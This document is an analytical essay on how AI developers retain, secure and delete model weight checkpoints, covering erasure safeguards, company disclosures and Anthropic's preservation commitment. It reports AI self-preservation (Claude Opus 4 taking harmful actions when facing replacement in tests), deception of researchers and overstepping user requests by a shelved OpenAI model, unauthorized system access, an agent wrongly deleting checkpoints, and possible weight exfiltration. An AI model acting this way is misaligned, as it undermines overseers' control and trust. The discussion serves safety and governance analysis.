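A developer can also destroy a checkpoint that it should have kept. Someone might enter the wrong copy number, a legal hold might arrive late, or an employee might want to get rid of evidence. Cryptographic erasure makes such losses more serious because it can take effect in a fraction of a second and nobody can undo it.

A waiting period before the final erasure gives people time to object. The extra storage it requires depends on which checkpoints it covers. In the worked schedule, holding both copies of all 480 rollback checkpoints for another seven days would add 6,720 copy-days, an increase of about a third. Holding the 18 evaluation and research copies for the same time would add only 126, or less than 1 percent. It therefore makes sense to delete routine saves on time and reserve the waiting period for checkpoints that would be hard to replace.

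Only one copy has to be kept through the waiting period. In the example, staff can erase C-20418 and the 4-bit version on April 16 and keep C-20377 until April 30, which adds 14 copy-days instead of the 42 from keeping all three. They can also disable the key for those two weeks, so that nobody can read the file unless an approver restores access. A thief could still steal both the file and the disabled key, but employees can't use the waiting period as an unofficial extension.

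A second approver can catch some mistakes before the waiting period begins. myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST control that requires two technically qualified people to carry out the erasure together, which protects against errors and false claims of erasure. NIST suggests rotating the role among staff to make collusion harder. A companion control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, applies the same rule to backups.

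If two people must approve each deletion, and each would miss a mistaken one 5 percent of the time, both would miss it only once in 400 cases if they worked independently. The second person may trust the first, so each should check the copy number and the reason for deletion separately. Two-person approval creates no new copies, but a checkpoint stays exposed for longer if an approver is on holiday. A named deputy for each approver would reduce the delay.

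Two people can't review 60 routine deletions a day, so software has to handle them. This fits records practice, since ISO counts software as an "agent" if it routinely performs records processes. An AI agent with broad access to the training cluster is riskier than a fixed deletion program because it chooses its own steps. If told to free up disk space, it might delete the last copy of an important checkpoint because the file is large and nobody has opened it for months.

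The developer can let AI agents propose deletions and leave the erasure to a simpler program with fixed rules. That program would not erase a checkpoint that is under a hold or has no recorded approval. It could also stop and alert a person if deletions rose well above normal, for example to more than 100 in a day. Neither the program nor the agents should be able to change legal holds or the deletion log.

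These limits add little exposure, except when a false alarm delays a legitimate deletion. One of them can even reduce it. The account that performs deletions doesn't need permission to read the weights, and without it, an attacker who takes over the account could destroy checkpoints but not steal them.

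## What AI developers disclose, and why formal schedules appear rare

Governments often publish their retention schedules, but companies seldom do. The US National Archives' rules for federal technology records are public, whereas Arthur Andersen's document policy became famous because prosecutors took the firm to court. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a schedule for its checkpoints. The lack of published schedules is weak evidence that developers don't have them, since a company with a good schedule would have reasons to keep it private. For example, a thief could use it to learn which old models still exist and roughly how long each one will be kept.

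### Public statements from six developers

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) contains the clearest public rule. The company promises that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use.

Anthropic's other documents are more about protecting weights than about how long to keep them. Its *voluntary commitments* page describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with California's SB 53 and which covers how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic also expects to publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses its models and security controls. It doesn't appear to have published how many copies of its weights it holds or any dates for destroying them.

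Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about their risks, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is another possible source. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the filing. Her summary includes catastrophic risks to humanity and four models that gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It doesn't mention how long the company keeps weights, though a short news article could easily leave that out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a discussion of "data retention issues" with the model Claude Fable while explaining a weak quarter for sales, so the issues presumably concern customers' data rather than weights.

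OpenAI has said less. In a 2024 post about its research infrastructure, the company said that more than one person has to approve access to the storage that holds research weights. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which also deals with who can access the weights, adds security requirements for more capable models.

The best-known statement about keeping an OpenAI model comes from a social media post by its CEO, Sam Altman. In a farewell to GPT-4 when the company discontinued it in 2025, he wrote that OpenAI would "proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" to give to historians one day, LatestLY reported. Altman gave a purpose and an audience, which is more than most developers have offered, but he didn't give a date for the handover or say who looks after the drive. Taken literally, this is also a poor archiving plan, because the copy would be lost if the drive failed. Altman was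 probably being sentimental rather than announcing a policy.

In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks whether the company preserves the weights of a retired model such as GPT-4o or permanently deletes them. The user would accept offline storage that the public could never use. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

The question became more pressing on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*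 that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

OpenAI does not appear to have said what happened to the weights. "Shelved" could mean that it kept one encrypted file in a vault, kept dozens of copies on research servers, or destroyed every copy. It had good reasons to keep the weights for a while, to test safeguards against deception, and equally good reasons to limit the number of copies.

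The other developers' published frameworks don't appear to set retention periods either. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security that broadly matches RAND's levels, which have no end date for weights. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework calls for stopping development of a model that reaches the highest risk category and restricting access to a small number of experts, but it doesn't require Meta to delete the model. In its 2025 framework, xAI aims for enough security to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state.

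Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its own retention period matters only for what it didn't release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models, Meta those of its Llama models, and xAI those of some older models. DeepSeek also published intermediate checkpoints from one of its early language models in 2023, but such releases are unusual among companies near the frontier.

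| Developer | Protection of weights | Number of copies | Preservation | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compliance framework and risk reports | None apparent | Released models and some internal ones, for at least the company's lifetime | A last resort in its 2024 safety policy, since revised |
| OpenAI | Several people approve access to research weights | None apparent | Altman's remark about GPT-4 | None apparent |
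| Google DeepMind | Levels based on RAND's | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Meta | Few experts may use the riskiest models | None apparent | Llama weights are public | None apparent |
| xAI | Security against non-state thieves | None apparent | Some older weights are public | None apparent |
| DeepSeek | None apparent | None apparent | Weights of main models are public | None apparent |

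### What Anthropic's promise covers

Anthropic's commitment is a retention rule of sorts, and it can be laid out like a schedule entry.

| Field | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Material covered | Weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use |
| Trigger | Not stated |
| Period | At least the lifetime of the company |
| Action at the end | Not stated |
| Number and location of copies | Not stated |
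| Person or role responsible | Not stated |
| Exceptions | None stated |

Anthropic's promise sets a minimum retention period for certain models but doesn't limit how long any model can be kept. It doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints, so Anthropic could delete them all the day after training ends or keep them for decades without breaking the promise.

"Significant internal use" is the hardest phrase to apply. If Anthropic trained a model like GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it after testing, the promise would cover it only if the testing or other use by employees counted as significant. A model that hundreds of engineers used for months would surely qualify, but one that a safety team examined for three weeks might not, even though researchers could learn a lot from it later.

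Anthropic's announcement also leaves open what happens to the weights when the retention period ends. Companies merge and go bankrupt, and in a bankruptcy the weights would be among the most valuable assets for sale. A full schedule entry could name an archive or another trusted body to receive the weights, or require the company to destroy them before it closes.

Anthropic describes preservation as a "small and low-cost first step", and storage does cost little. If a company released six models a year, each with 2 TB of weights, and kept one copy of each, it would have 60 models after ten years. Storing them at the archive price used earlier would cost about $1,600 a year. But the 60 copies would add up to 21,900 copy-days a year, more than the 19,630 for an entire training run in the worked schedule. The extra risk of theft would be small if all 60 were in one isolated store, and larger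 if they were scattered.

Keeping a model running is much more expensive than keeping the file. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in line with the number of models. Even so, it kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on January 5, 2026. Paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company isn't promising this for every model. The case shows why "retirement" is a risky trigger for a retention period. A schedule that deleted working copies 90 days after retirement would have removed them in April, while customers were still using them.

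### Reactions to the promise

Anthropic gives four reasons for being cautious about retiring models: some users are attached to particular ones, researchers can still learn from old ones, models may behave badly to avoid replacement, and models might have interests of their own. The third reason comes from tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when facing replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement more gently will reduce such behavior. Its announcement doesn't include an experiment showing that a promise to keep the weights has this effect.

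In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise for going further than anything he had seen from other laboratories, and wanted the company to find practical ways to preserve access too.

Olle Häggström was more worried in *On model weight preservation*. His main objection, which the essay *Model weight preservation* quotes at length, concerns a model that turns out after release to have extremely dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons, so the company has to shut it down quickly. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic shouldn't honor its commitment to preserve weights in that situation and, because the situation is plausible, shouldn't have made it.

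*Model weight preservation* argues that nobody would believe an absolute promise, so making one wouldn't help humans strike deals with AI systems that don't share their goals. A commitment with stated safety exceptions might be more credible. This seems right, and a retention schedule is a good place to state the exceptions. Anthropic could name the conditions under which it would destroy a released model, such as being unable to secure it, and the executives who would have to agree.

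The same essay considers whether preservation would benefit the models themselves. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally, and describes three candidates for what would have to survive. The first is the model as an abstract pattern, which exists as long as at least one machine holds the weights. The second is a hardware instance, the model as it runs on a particular machine. The third is a thread, the series of hardware instances that handle one conversation.

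Storing one file of a model's weights keeps the abstract pattern in existence, but according to the essay, this may not be survival in any sense worth having. If scientists stored a man's DNA and grew new people from it after his death, he would have no reason to expect to wake up as one of them. Weights, unlike DNA, encode most of a model's psychology, but the essay argues that a double of the man in a distant galaxy, with the same genes and psychology, wouldn't help him survive either.

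To preserve hardware instances, the developer would have to keep every machine that ran the model, with the weights still on it. The essay reports cost estimates from three chatbots for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put storing a single copy at under $100 a year and keeping all the hardware at between a million and a hundred million times as much. Chatbot estimates are unreliable, but the first figure is in line with the archive price above, and the gap is so wide that precision hardly matters. Preserving threads poses the same problem, since one conversation may run on many machines.

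The essay therefore judges the promise to be a good precedent with doubtful direct benefits. It suggests one cheap improvement with no apparent downside: keeping the original hardware copy, from which all others descend, because it may have a better claim to whatever matters in survival. In a retention schedule, however, a rule tied to one physical device would prevent a developer from replacing a failing drive and complicate moving the last copy to a safer building. Records practice allows both because it treats two files with the same fingerprint as interchangeable.

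Another suggestion is to ask the models what they prefer. Anthropic already interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for better support for users who would miss it. Instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 told the essay's author that they would prefer modified weights to exact preservation. Such answers can depend on how the interviewer phrases the question, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them, but they suggest that a model would not necessarily ask for a permanent, unaltered file.

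### Possible reasons for the missing schedules

The simplest explanation for the rarity of formal schedules is that nobody requires them. Neither the AI laws of the EU, California and New York nor RAND's security levels set a retention period for weights. This is also the best-supported explanation, because anyone can check the texts. But companies sometimes make commitments that no law requires, as Anthropic did when it promised to preserve its models, so the absence of a rule can't fully explain why no company has volunteered an end date for retention.

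Some developers may also have schedules they haven't published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which calls for an internal registry of storage locations. At least four companies should therefore have part of a copy register, but it is unknown whether any of them has added classes and end dates.

Storage costs give managers little reason to raise the subject. In the worked schedule, keeping everything for a year costs $3.1 million, about 4 percent of GPT-4's reported training cost. Mills reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments. A storage bill of a few million dollars wouldn't stand out next to commitments of that size, and a company that reviews its largest expenses first may never get to it. Cheap storage explains why nobody feels pressed to delete checkpoints, but it doesn't show that anybody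 has considered the risk of theft and accepted it.

Researchers' wish to keep their options open is easier to document. Anthropic cites research on past models as a reason for its promise and says it wants to avoid irreversibly closing doors. OpenAI needed an old version of GPT-4o within days of replacing it. Open projects have found uses for checkpoints that nobody could have predicted when they were saved. These examples are a fair argument for keeping some classes of checkpoint for a long time, but they don't explain the lack of a schedule, since a schedule can allow long retention and still require researchers to name a project.

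Formal schedules may also be rare because companies treat weights as software. The person who starts a training run chooses the retention settings in Orbax or a similar library, and a records manager would normally never see them. This explanation fits the public evidence well, but only the companies know whether their records policies mention weights.

Lawyers may be wary of destroying anything while copyright suits are under way, especially after OpenAI was ordered to disclose internal messages about two deleted book datasets. Still, the direct evidence concerns datasets and chat logs, and no developer has publicly said that its lawyers blocked the deletion of checkpoints. Legal caution is also a reason to adopt a schedule before any dispute begins.

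Formal schedules may also be rare because nobody is responsible for setting them. The training team creates checkpoints, the security team guards the servers, lawyers issue holds, and the evaluation team knows which versions it tested, so each can reasonably assume that someone else decides when to delete a file. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing how the companies divide their work. One small hint is that Anthropic published both of its posts on preserving models under alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as intended), not under security or legal policy. This may show only who wrote the posts, but the people who have publicly shown the most interest in old weights seem to be those who want to keep them.

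Only Anthropic has clearly and publicly said that it wants to preserve models for their own sake, and this is one of several motives it has. The motive can't explain practice at companies that have never expressed it. It could become more important, however, because the argument isn't obviously limited to released models. If a finished model might have interests, so might the checkpoint from a thousand steps earlier, and a developer that accepted this would have hundreds of candidates for permanent storage from each run. Anthropic has avoided the problem by limiting its commitment to models that are released or used significantly within the company. That limit is practical, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't offer a moral argument for it.

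The best-supported explanation for the apparent rarity of formal schedules is a combination of low storage costs, software defaults and the lack of a legal requirement. Each would make a schedule less likely even if everyone at the company agreed that it was a good idea.

### How well other organizations follow their schedules

An organization that has a retention schedule may not follow it. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how 15 senior officials at four agencies managed their email. Federal law required the agencies to preserve messages that counted as records, but they weren't doing so properly for about half of the officials. The auditors attributed this partly to weak training and oversight and to the large volume of email.

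Companies have had more trouble deleting information than keeping it. In a 2010 survey of large companies by the Compliance, Governance and Oversight Council, 98 percent of respondents considered legally defensible disposal a key goal of managing their information, but only 22 percent said their companies could do it. The exact figures don't deserve much trust, because the survey is old and the council, founded by a company that sold retention software, had a commercial interest in finding a problem. The overall finding is believable, because employees are much more likely to get into trouble for deleting the wrong file than for keeping too much.

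A 2019 Danish case shows how a company can formally follow its retention schedule without achieving the schedule's purpose. Taxa 4x35, a Copenhagen taxi firm, had a rule that it would stop identifying customers in its trip records after two years. It deleted their names on time but kept their phone numbers for another three years because its database used the numbers to link records. The Danish data protection authority found that nearly nine million trips could still be traced to individuals and proposed a fine. A developer that deletes the optimizer's data from old checkpoints and records them as cleaned up would make much the same mistake.

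Compliance should be easier for most checkpoints than it was for email. Officials had to judge thousands of messages one at a time, whereas training software writes most checkpoints in a standard format and could attach a class and an end date to each. But there is no reason to expect AI companies to do better than anyone else with copies that researchers make by hand, which are the most likely to be forgotten.

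### The case for informal practice

One could reasonably argue that a frontier developer doesn't need a formal retention schedule. Automatic rules already delete most routine saves within hours or days. The people who work with the few dozen checkpoints that matter know them well, and storing those checkpoints costs almost nothing. If security is strong, keeping an extra checkpoint adds hardly any risk, as the earlier calculations confirm. A formal schedule would take up scarce staff time and could lead software to delete a checkpoint that someone still needed. Experience at other organizations suggests that many written schedules would go unfollowed anyway. No frontier developer appears to have publicly reported the theft of a forgotten checkpoint.

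Much of this is correct, and it is a reason against an elaborate schedule. If a developer could either write a schedule or search its network for forgotten copies, it should search, because those copies accounted for nearly all of the theft risk in the worked example.

The argument is weakest where it relies on people's memories. Suppose 15 percent of staff leave each year. After three years, about 39 percent of the people who knew why a checkpoint exists will have left, and AI companies reorganize often enough that many of the rest will have changed roles. Whoever finds the file then has to guess whether it is safe to delete, and will usually keep it. Informal practice therefore becomes steadily less reliable as checkpoints age.

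The lack of reported thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, especially if it keeps no list of its copies. Companies also have reasons not to publicize a theft they discover.

A schedule that would answer most of these objections fits on a page. It would keep the existing automatic rule for routine saves, require a named owner and an end date for anything kept longer, and list the few models that nobody may delete without executive approval. The danger of wrongful deletion is a reason to write that list down, because a cleanup script in an informal system can't reliably identify the last copy of a model.

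Developers could also show that they have such a system without publishing its details or helping a thief locate the checkpoints. A company that already issues regular risk reports could include how many checkpoints more than a year old it holds, the share with a named owner and an end date, and the date of its last search for unregistered copies.
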